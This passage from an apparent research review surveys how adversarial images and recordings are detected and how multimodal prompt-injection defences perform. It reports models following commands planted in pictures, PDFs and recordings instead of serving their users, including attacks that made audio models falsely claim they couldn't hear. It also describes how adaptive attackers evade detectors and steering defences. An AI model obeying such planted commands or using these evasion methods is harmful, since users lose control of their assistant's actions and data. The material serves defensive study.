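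Training a model to reason at length has no consistent effect either. Pramono and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more unanswerable questions with its reasoning turned on, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the ordinary version. About a quarter of the made-up answers sampled from the reasoning version left out a doubt that appeared in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded definite answers without penalising speculation, but they could not test this without access to the rewards.

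## Can deliberately perturbed images and recordings be detected?

When blur hides part of a medicine label, the model has less evidence, and its internal confidence often falls. But a seller who doctors the photograph of a scratched phone chooses each small change for its effect on the model's answer, and can choose changes that make the model confident in a wrong answer.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that an attacker can easily control the confidence a network reports. Suppose a network gives "tank" and "ambulance" a score each and converts the scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, so that only the gap between the scores matters. If "ambulance" leads by 0.1, its probability is 52%. If it leads by 4, its probability is 98%. An attacker who can just barely flip the label often needs only a somewhat larger change to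 make the network highly confident. A detector therefore has to measure something that the attacker either overlooked or can't control without spoiling the attack.

### What detectors measure

The detectors that need the least computation use the model's confidence, flagging pictures for which the probability of the top label is unusual. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested this method on 45 combinations of three sets of small pictures, three image encoders and five kinds of attack. The AUROC ranged from 0.58, not much better than guessing, to almost 1.00. On two of the picture sets, the method did worst against an attack that lets the attacker set by how much the wrong label must outscore the others, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.74. On the third set, Tiny-ImageNet, the same attack was the easiest to detect.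 Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't explain this difference. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 labels, so perhaps the model seldom gives any label a high probability on unaltered pictures, and a confident mistake stands out.

Other detectors measure how far a picture lies from normal data inside the model. The encoder's numbers for a picture act as the coordinates of a point, and sound pictures tend to cluster. A detector can measure the distance to the nearest sound pictures, or the distance to the middle of the cluster with an allowance for its shape:

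d² = (v − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − m)

Here v is the new picture's point, m is the average of the unperturbed pictures, and S measures how much they vary in each direction. A distance of 2 units from the average in a direction where unperturbed pictures typically vary by 1 counts the same as 20 units where they typically vary by 10. The method relies on perturbed pictures landing in unusual places, and an attacker can try to make ones that don't.

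Another approach is to change the picture slightly and measure how much the model's output changes. A crop or a little blur hardly affects what an ordinary photograph shows, but it may disrupt a perturbation computed for the exact pixels. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes such a detector for three small vision-language models that write descriptions of pictures, so its evidence is more relevant to assistants than most. The system makes ten altered copies of each picture using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. It then runs the original and the copies through the vision encoder and computes the average similarity between the copies' results and the original's. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 95% of clean pictures pass, and the model answers as usual for any picture that passes. For the rest, the model describes all eleven versions. If the descriptions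 disagree, a larger language model, which never receives the picture, writes a new description from the points they share.

The detector caught between 91% and 99.9% of the perturbed pictures and passed 93–96% of the unperturbed ones. The defence also repaired much of the damage. The model LLaVA's descriptions scored 0.722 for similarity to human-written ones when the pictures were unperturbed and 0.268 under the most damaging attack, and the defence raised the lower score to 0.716. Pictures that passed the first check took 1.9 seconds to process instead of 1.8, while those that went through every stage took 22.9.

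One of the three attacks in Kadvil and colleagues' study took cropping into account. Under that attack, LLaVA scored 0.360 with no defence, 0.359 with crops as the only transformation, and 0.673 with the full mixture of transformations. An attacker who anticipates one transformation can evidently cancel its benefit, and the study includes no attack that anticipates the whole detector. The method can also fail if the same mistake appears in most of the copies. Given a very noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model described a third in most copies, and the final description included it too.

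Detectors can also use questions unrelated to the picture. *PIP* (2024) asks a vision-language model something like "Is there a clock?" and records its attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. These patterns are regular for unperturbed pictures. A simple classifier trained on them caught more than 98% of perturbed pictures, and over 90% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed. The seller of the phone would have prepared the photograph for questions about the phone's condition, not about clocks.

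### Seventy descriptions of one picture

Vashagh and Razavi-Far combine several of these ideas. They use CLIP-style models, in which an image encoder and a text encoder are trained together to produce similar lists of numbers for a photograph and its caption. Such a model can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a ship" and choosing the closest. The attacks in the study alter a picture so that the model chooses a wrong phrase.

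The detector compares the picture with 70 other descriptions, which are not tied to the labels. They fall into seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. If v is the picture's list of numbers and tᵢ the list for the i-th description, both scaled to length 1, the similarity is

sᵢ = v · tᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The 70 similarities form the picture's response profile. An attacker who makes a ship resemble an aeroplane targets the label phrases, and may leave an odd pattern of matches with food, plants and people.

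The detector then condenses the profile into 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of them are the total, average, spread and maximum of the positive similarities in each of the seven categories. Two more measure how evenly the matches are distributed across the categories and how far ahead the leading category is.

Eight numbers measure whether related descriptions get related scores. The detector links each description to those closest to it in meaning and computes, among other things,

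E = Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where the sum runs over linked pairs and wᵢⱼ is the strength of each link. If a picture matches one description of a vehicle strongly and a nearly identical one weakly, E goes up. Other numbers in this group locate the worst disagreements and measure how much the profile changes when the detector smooths it across the links.

Of the remaining five numbers, two measure how far the two leading categories deviate from the profiles of clean pictures. Two more measure how much the results change under weak transformations, such as a small shift, mild blur or a change in contrast, and the last is the length of the picture's list before scaling. A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the 43 numbers into a single suspicion score. Training changes only this network, not the CLIP-style model.

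When the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.999. When they trained it on one attack, PGD, and tested it on the other four, its AUROC was still between 0.90 and 0.998. That is encouraging, because a detector in use would face attacks its developers had never seen. Confidence alone did better than the trained detector in 6 of the 45 combinations, all on Tiny-ImageNet.

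In a separate comparison, the attack procedure also tried to evade the detector. These are the AUROCs for one set of small colour pictures, CIFAR-10, and closely related versions of one encoder:

| Attack | Confidence alone | Profile, trained on this attack | Profile, trained on PGD only | Profile, attack takes the detector into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (repeated small steps) | 0.900 | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
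| CW (favours the smallest change) | 0.704 | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| Flow (bends the picture slightly) | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |

The last column averages 0.793 on CIFAR-10, and the average on a second set, STL-10, was 0.838. The four detectors based on distance from normal data did worse under the same conditions, averaging 0.66 to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 to 0.75 on STL-10. So the response profile contains extra information. But at 0.793, a perturbed picture gets a lower suspicion score than a sound one in about a fifth of random pairs, and a more skilful evasive attack could push the average lower.

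Much of the detector's success comes from the transformations. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the PGD attack, the detector caught 74.1% of perturbed pictures with the category summaries alone, and adding only the two measurements of stability raised this to 88.3%. The complete detector caught 92.9% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, though most of its alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. The extra views also take time, and the full detector needed about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre chip, compared with 6 for the confidence score.

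The study tested systems that choose a label from a list, on pictures as small as 32 by 32 pixels. An assistant writes free text about far more detailed photographs, and its language model adds many steps between the encoder and the answer. It is unclear whether the same profile would reveal an attack aimed at the answer.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The gap between the last two columns of the table has a long history. By 2017, many attempts to make classifiers label perturbed pictures correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting the pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type but had no access to the trained detector.

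Three of the ten detectors relied on a neural network trained to recognise perturbed pictures. One of these caught 98.5% of perturbed handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew the detector evaded it every time with changes only about 10% larger. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it caught only 70% of perturbed pictures even when the attacker was unaware of it, and it raised false alarms on 40% of unperturbed ones. An attacker who can fool one network can usually fool a second as well, and Carlini and Wagner found this type of detector the least effective.

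Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between perturbed and ordinary digits, but the difference had a trivial cause. The digits in this collection sit in the middle of the picture, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. Typical perturbations changed these pixels slightly, creating patterns that hardly ever appear in ordinary digits. The difference vanished on colour photographs, which have no such border. An attacker could also have left the border alone.

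One detector that looks for images far from normal data failed on CIFAR-10, where it scored the perturbed picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time. It worked better on digits, where evading it took changes almost twice as large, which people could begin to notice.

The best of the ten detectors ran each picture through the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged pictures whose results varied. It caught 95% of perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker didn't know about it. It still caught 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them in the colour pictures.

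If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector withstood an informed attacker. The basic difficulty with evaluating detectors is that an attack may fail because the detector is good or because the attack was bad.

Keeping the detector secret didn't help much. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute on different data and attacked that instead. The resulting pictures evaded the real detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without a detector. Developers of commercial assistants might hope to protect a detector by not publishing it. A secret commercial system could be harder to evade than this result suggests, because the test used handwritten digits and the attacker knew how the developers had trained the detector.

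The 2017 results changed how researchers test detectors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that every proposed defence should come with an attempt at an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is finished and with knowledge of how it works. If the developers then improve the defence, they need a new attack. Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, preferably 1%. They pointed out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or useless, depending on which mistakes it makes.

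By 2020, developers routinely tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences that had already been tested this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated and needed careful tuning to each defence. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of four leading detector-protected classifiers to 0% without the detectors flagging any of the pictures.

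Detectors still have some use despite this record. Someone who applies a published attack to a marketplace photograph may know nothing about the assistant's defences, and many detectors catch such attacks. But performance against unaware attackers is closer to a best case than to an average, and the developers of a widely used assistant should expect some attackers to study it.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

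*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that something is wrong with a picture than to work out what it originally showed. Against an attacker limited to changes of a given size, the advantage is at most a factor of two, if computing time doesn't matter.

Some systems can reject a picture as suspicious instead of labeling it. Such a system is called robust on a picture x up to size e if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance e of x. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that rejects everything.

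Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything. The classifier receives an altered picture y, which lies within e/2 of the unknown original x. If the detector accepts y, the classifier returns the label of y. If the detector rejects y, the classifier searches all pictures within e/2 of y for a picture z that the detector accepts, and returns the label of z.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is itself within e/2 of y and the detector accepts x. It may find some other picture first, but that does no harm. The distance from x to z can't be greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z:

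d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

So z is within e of the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a picture under a wrong label. Since it accepted z, the label must be right. The same reasoning applies if the detector accepted y straight away. If the detector is robust up to size e on 75% of pictures, the new classifier is robust up to e/2 on at least 75%.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. They can normally detect twice as many errors as they can correct. For example, if a sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped copies because the three no longer agree, but taking the majority corrects only one.

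The classifier implied by a detector is far too slow to use, but Tramèr's aim was to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to four steps in either direction, there are 9 to the power of 3,072 pictures to search. One detector from 2019 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

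Most of those papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they applied to every attack. Some had used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. One of these claimed to detect perturbed digits well, but its limit on changes was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector could tell that the image had been changed.

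A defender of these detectors could reply that an impossibly slow classifier would be no breakthrough, because slow classifiers might be much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether they are, but some evidence suggests that classifiers are held back by a lack of data, not computing power. Classifiers trained on perturbed pictures can already label every perturbed picture in their CIFAR-10 training set correctly, but they do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier uses the same training data as the detector, so it would have overcome this problem without extra examples. The theory also fits results for detectors with mathematical guarantees, which cover changes about twice as large as classifiers with such guarantees do at similar accuracy.

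The theorem leaves room for useful detectors. It covers the worst possible change within a limit, while a real attacker may be lazy or poorly informed. It also applies only to measures of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for a conspicuous patch stuck onto a picture, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition. And the proof is about choosing between labels, so it doesn't transfer directly to an assistant that writes paragraphs. But if a new detector appears to catch nearly every attack on an assistant whose vision encoder is still easy to fool, a weak test is a more likely explanation than a large advance.

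### Recordings

Most research on perturbed sound concerns speech recognisers, which only transcribe recordings. Video has received even less attention than sound. Only four of the studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate are specifically about video.

A recording unfolds over time, which allows a check that a still picture doesn't. A recogniser should transcribe the first few seconds in much the same way whether or not it also receives the rest. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares these two transcripts, and another that compares transcripts from several different recognisers. *WaveGuard* (2021) compares transcripts before and after changing the sound, much as Kadvil and colleagues compare descriptions of altered pictures. Its developers also tested it with attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. These attacks defeated simple compression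 and filtering, but were less effective against transformations that rebuild the sound from features important to human hearing. Because the developers ran this test themselves, the history of image detectors is a reason to treat the result with caution.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, vary the recogniser's arithmetic and leave the sound alone. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer digits, and ordinary speech gives almost the same transcript either way, while a finely tuned perturbation often stops working. Their detector transcribes a recording at three levels of precision and averages the differences:

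D = (W₁₂ + W₁₃ + W₂₃) / 3

Each W is the share of words that differ between two transcripts. If all three transcripts are identical, D is 0. The detector flags a recording if its D is far above the usual values for ordinary speech.

On English speech and four types of recogniser, the AUROC of this method ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. A method that adds random noise until the transcript changes scored 0.70 to 0.91. Comparing part of a recording with the whole scored 0.81 to 0.96 but failed completely on recordings of one or two words, a serious gap for voice commands. The most accurate detector, DistriBlock, measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, and scored 0.94 to 0.99. So uncertainty can reveal an attack well if the attacker has not tried to hide it.

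Pizarro and colleagues then let the attacker optimise against each defence, including two hybrids of their method and DistriBlock. They used German recordings and three versions of one recogniser:

| Detector | AUROC, attacker unaware | AUROC, attacker aware | Speech relative to added noise, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying precision | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
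| Hybrid, both scores combined | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Hybrid, uncertainty at all three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

All the attacks produced exactly the transcript the attacker wanted, and two of the detectors became no better than guessing, but the attacks needed louder noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, speech carries about 60 times as much energy as the added noise. At 0 decibels they are equal, and anyone listening would hear that something was wrong.

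Audible noise can reveal a perturbed recording if somebody listens to it. A father who plays a voice message before asking an assistant to summarise it would notice the noise, but nobody would if the assistant processed his messages overnight. A separate check for noise could catch some of these recordings, but would also flag calls from a windy street.

Apart from the added audible noise, the results for recordings are much like those for images. Detectors do well against attackers who don't know about them but lose most of their advantage against those who do. Tramèr's proof holds for any measure of distance that satisfies the detour condition, so it also covers recordings, at least where a system picks from a fixed list of commands. The audible noise isn't clear evidence that recordings are easier to protect, because the best image detector of 2017 also forced attackers to make larger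 changes, and researchers have tested far fewer audio detectors.

Audio-language models are in one respect harder to protect than speech recognisers, because they reply in free text and there may be no transcript to compare. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tests several defences against perturbations that make such models misbehave. When the researchers had WaveGuard compare the model's output probabilities instead of transcripts, its AUROC fell below 0.6. Hiding part of the recording from the model and measuring how much those probabilities changed gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85. The researchers attribute the limited success to overconfidence, since the model's answer to a perturbed recording kept such a high probability that hiding part of the recording made little difference.

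They also asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of benign recordings. It missed almost all attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear the recording, because such replies look like ordinary behaviour. Asking an assistant to review its own answer is therefore a poor safeguard against wrong answers that seem normal.

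A detector based on attention did much better. It compared how strongly the reply depended on the recording with how strongly it depended on the user's request. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers weakened the part of the attack that shifts attention, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Running this detector requires access to the model's internals, so for a commercial assistant the developer would have to provide it.

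## Can an assistant be trained to notice and report a manipulated input?

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a school algebra quiz with five problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, that was invisible on the page. Both assistants solved it correctly (t is 3 or 8) and noted that it wasn't part of the visible quiz. Claude added that it had included the problem for completeness.

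A PDF can hold machine-readable text separate from the picture of the page, which lets people search the document or have a computer read it aloud. The sixth problem was hidden in that text, and the assistants received it because software extracted it. An assistant that received only a picture of the page would have found five problems. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and did not control how it processed the file, so the test provides little evidence of how often this happens.

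The hidden layer also contained a question about any AI solver's maker and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly acted on any of these, and Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not instructions. The sixth problem got through because it looked like ordinary homework.

An assistant can resist a manipulated input by still doing what its user asked. It can also notice the manipulation, meaning that something in its processing distinguishes this input from a sound one, and it can report what it noticed. Howard's assistants noticed and reported the sixth problem but did not resist it. This did little harm, because a teacher who reads the note can cross out the extra answer. If the assistants had skipped the problem without saying so, the answer sheet would have been right,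 but the teacher would not have known that someone had tampered with the quiz. Nearly all the research on training measures only resistance.

### Steering a model back to its user

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a test of instructions embedded in images, video and sound. They attached the instruction to the side of a picture as a block of black text on white, spliced a three-second clip of such text into a video, or had a synthetic voice read the instruction somewhere in a recording. The user's question was about the original content, which stayed intact, so a model could always answer it.

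Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations reveal which instruction it is following. They ran each attacked input twice, once followed by the right answer to the user's question and once by the answer the attacker wanted, and trained linear probes to tell the two cases apart. In most layers the probes were right nearly 100% of the time, and the researchers conclude that models know whose instruction they are following. But the probes may partly have learned to distinguish answers about a picture from answers to an unrelated task. The steering experiment gives better evidence. Shifting the activations one way along the probe's weights made the model follow the user more often, and shifting them the other way made it follow the attacker more often.

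ARGUS turns this into a defence. The probe computes a score w·a + b from the model's internal numbers a, and the score is positive when the model is following the attacker. While the model writes its answer, ARGUS replaces a with a − αw, where

α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and τ is how far below zero the score typically lies when the model follows the user. The shift lowers the score by α‖w‖², to exactly −τ. With a score of 3, a τ of 1 and a ‖w‖² of 4, α is 1 and the new score is −1. If the score is already below −τ, α is 0 and there is no shift. The first token instead gets a fixed shift, to start the answer in the right direction.

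Several directions separate the two behaviours, but steering along some of them also damages ordinary answers. The researchers therefore searched for the combination of directions that made the right answer to the user's question most probable. Two more probes run before and after the steering. The first checks whether the input contains a command at all, so that the system doesn't steer clean inputs. The second checks whether the model is still following the attacker, and if so the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal.

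Lu and colleagues tested ARGUS on two open models of about seven billion parameters, one for images and video and one for audio:

| Input | Attacks completed, no defence | Attacks completed, ARGUS | Right answers under attack, no defence | Right answers under attack, ARGUS | Right answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
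| Audio | 12.6% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on clean inputs did not change, and the extra processing took 3 to 6 milliseconds. Another defence used an image-editing model to remove the command before the main model processed the image. It did slightly better on images but took 13 seconds per image and more than nine minutes per video.

Simply telling the model to be suspicious often backfired. An instruction to watch for such attacks reduced the rate of completed attacks on images from 25.1% to 10.7%, but on audio it raised the rate from 12.6% to 27.9%, and correct answers under attack fell from 45.6% to 7.5%. An instruction to ignore any commands in the input made results worse for all three kinds of input. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the command it should ignore.

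The near-zero attack rates come from an easy test. The test used different commands from training but inserted them in the same ways, so the first probe may have learned to recognise an added block of text or a synthetic voice. The test commands all followed a single template, and the attacker had no access to the model's weights.

ARGUS also detects attacks without reporting them. Its first probe identified attacked inputs in this test almost perfectly, but the system uses the result only to switch the steering on. The user receives either a normal answer or a refusal that does not mention an attack. A developer could display a warning whenever the probe flags an input, without retraining the model.

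### Training a model as if the command were blank

A spoken command can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't follow it. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter model on questions about recordings. It answered 60.6% correctly without an inserted command and 25.9% with one, although it followed the command, wholly or partly, in only 18.4% of cases. With ARGUS applied, it followed almost no commands but still answered only 33.1% correctly.

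Their own method, called ERASE, uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. Here both are copies of the same model. The copy that acts as teacher never changes, and it receives the attacked input with the command blanked out: a white patch in an image, silence in a recording, black frames in a video. The student receives the input with the command still in it and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, Q, with the teacher's, P, and penalises the difference:

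penalty = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a recording of a barking dog contains a spoken command to print a nonsense word, and a user asks what animal it is. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the nonsense word 0.1, while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is about 1.76. The penalty is 0 when they agree. The researchers know where each command is because they inserted it. Once trained, the student reads attacked inputs directly, without blanking.

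Silencing the command worked better than giving the teacher the original recording, which had no gap. Both methods stopped the attacks, but the audio model's error rate in transcribing ordinary speech rose from 8% to 22% with the original recording and to 9% with the silenced one. Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to timing, since silence keeps the two recordings the same length and leaves the command as the only difference.

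They trained on roughly 10,000 examples for images, 8,000 for audio and 19,000 for video, and tested on 1,000 of each. Their comparison included SecOPD, a similar distillation method that other researchers designed for commands in text. These are the results for the three-billion-parameter model, with the share of right answers first and the share of commands followed, at least in part, second:

| Defence | Audio | Images | Video |
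|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 60.6% / – | 51.7% / – | 38.0% / – |
| None | 25.9% / 18.4% | 42.6% / 4.8% | 20.2% / 29.0% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 28.6% / 10.2% | 44.2% / 4.4% | 15.1% / 38.2% |
| Random noise added to the input | 33.7% / 0% | 37.1% / 0% | 18.0% / 11.4% |
| ARGUS | 33.1% / 0.1% | 49.8% / 0% | 36.8% / 0.8% |
| SecOPD | 58.5% / 0% | 51.7% / 0% | 36.6% / 0% |
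| ERASE | 60.1% / 0% | 54.1% / 0% | 39.4% / 0% |

ERASE did little harm to performance on other tasks. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed within a percentage point of the original 58.5%, and speech transcription errors rose by no more than a point. ARGUS did much worse on these tests, largely because its final filter refused harmless questions.

The test commands were all requests for a random string, so the researchers also tried 75 other commands, such as orders to switch language or insert an advertisement. A seven-billion-parameter version with no defence followed 59.2% of these when they appeared in recordings. With ERASE, neither model followed more than 0.4% in any medium.

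The researchers constructed each attack once and used it against every method without adapting it to the defence, and they list robustness to adaptive attacks as untested. Given the history of perturbation detectors, a rate of zero against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who studies the system. The method also assumes that the command occupies its own region of the picture. Bagdasaryan's technique blends an instruction into the whole picture, so a trainer couldn't blank out the instruction without blanking out the picture too.

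ERASE has a further consequence that matters a good deal for reporting. Hong and colleagues measure how much a command still influences a model by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with the command present, Q, and blanked out, S:

D = ½ [KL(Q‖S) + KL(S‖Q)]

KL is the penalty from before, taken here in both directions. On audio, D was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. If D were zero, each possible reply would be as likely with the command as without it, including the reply "someone has inserted a command into this recording." A model cannot report something that has no effect on what it writes, so fully achieving this objective would rule out reporting, at least for the sort of questions used in training.

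The same data could be used to train a model to report injected commands as well as ignore them. Each training example records the command's location and content, which a useful report would include. A trainer could reward the student for answering the user's question and then adding that it had ignored an order spoken near the end of the recording. The training would also need many clean recordings, or the model might learn to warn about everything. Similarly, the models that Ahmed and colleagues trained on blank and wrong images began to decline some good ones. Neither ARGUS nor ERASE includes a reward for reporting.

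### Commands in plain view

Even plainly visible text in a picture can cause a model to stray from its task. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, printed short tasks on plain backgrounds in large, readable type and asked models to transcribe them. One picture contained a request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative" instead of transcribing the request. It also translated a Chinese sentence when the picture included a request to do so.

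A program scores the reply by counting the single-character changes needed to turn it into the printed text and dividing by that text's length. The model passes if the result is below 0.1, which for a 200-character text means fewer than 20 changes.

These transcription items are part of a larger test, in Chinese and English, of whether models follow detailed instructions about images. Including them raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's overall score from 73.4 to 76.8 but lowered the other models' scores, by 0.1 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 6.7 for MiMo-VL-7B. Susceptibility evidently varies a lot among models of similar size.

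Xiao and colleagues then trained two models by reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples, rewarding each reply according to the share of instructions it satisfied. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score rose from 78.7 to 89.3, and InternVL-3.5-8B's rose from 64.6 to 87.6. Average scores on nine general benchmarks changed by less than half a point. However, Qwen reached 88.4 when the training left out the transcription examples, so most of its gain came from practice in following instructions of any kind. Xiao and colleagues don't report the transcription score separately, so it's hard to tell how much resistance to printed commands improved.

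This test measures whether a model resists instructions that appear in pictures, and the pictures are not really manipulated. Exam papers, recipes and road signs all contain many instructions, and a model that flagged every one as an attack would be useless. The model has to correctly identify whose request it is carrying out.

Training may already give text in pictures less authority than typed text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) argues that models learn in training to treat images as things to describe and typed text as something to act on. As a defence, it proposes converting untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, while keeping the user's own request typed. The same method works with speech if a synthetic voice reads the untrusted text aloud. The argument fits the 2023 finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that written commands in pictures failed on two open models.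 But Xiao's results show that text in pictures still has some authority, and an assistant that operates a computer from screenshots has to act on some of the text in them, such as button labels.

### What commercial developers measure

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 measures robustness by how often attackers get the model to obey commands they have planted. This is again a measure of resistance, and the published figures do not show how often the model told its user about an attempt.

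The security firm Gray Swan holds public competitions to find such attacks. From the entries, it selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many models, covering 37 scenarios where a successful attack would steal private data, delete files or spend money. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The figure was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

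Fable 5.1's failures were concentrated where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, the setting closest to reading a doctored screenshot. Attackers succeeded there 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the model used other tools. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showed a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, it resisted every attack in one coding test, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. These tests used different attacks, so the drop from 78.6% to 4.1% doesn't measure progress, though some of the improvement is probably real.

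Scores on a fixed set of attacks can also overstate a model's resistance until someone updates the set. In July, The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 Gray Swan attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, the reported benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates for the same two models were 4.8% and 6.5%. The Decoder also reported a success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 web browser scenarios, and its headline raised the possibility that browser attacks were solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

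Anthropic's September card includes a harder test with an attacking program that refines its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained the program against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. This is closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed collection is, though the program didn't adapt to the newest models. The attacks were in coding environments and so tell us about embedded instructions in general more than about pictures. The "probes" in the table are separate checks that inspect material before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction:

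| Model | Reasoning | Successful attempts | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% | 0.42% | 29 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% | 0.20% | 4 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

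Fable 5.1, the most capable of the three models, was the easiest to attack here, although it had the best score on the fixed collection. A buyer would therefore rank the models differently depending on which of the two tests they used.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to check who wrote a command. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an early and encouraging study published by OpenAI in January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think under several kinds of attack. In many of the tests, the attacks succeeded less often as thinking time grew, sometimes almost never, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. More time did not always help, particularly where the rules were ambiguous about what the model should do. The researchers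 also found that an attacker can target the reasoning itself by getting the model to think less or to reason unproductively.

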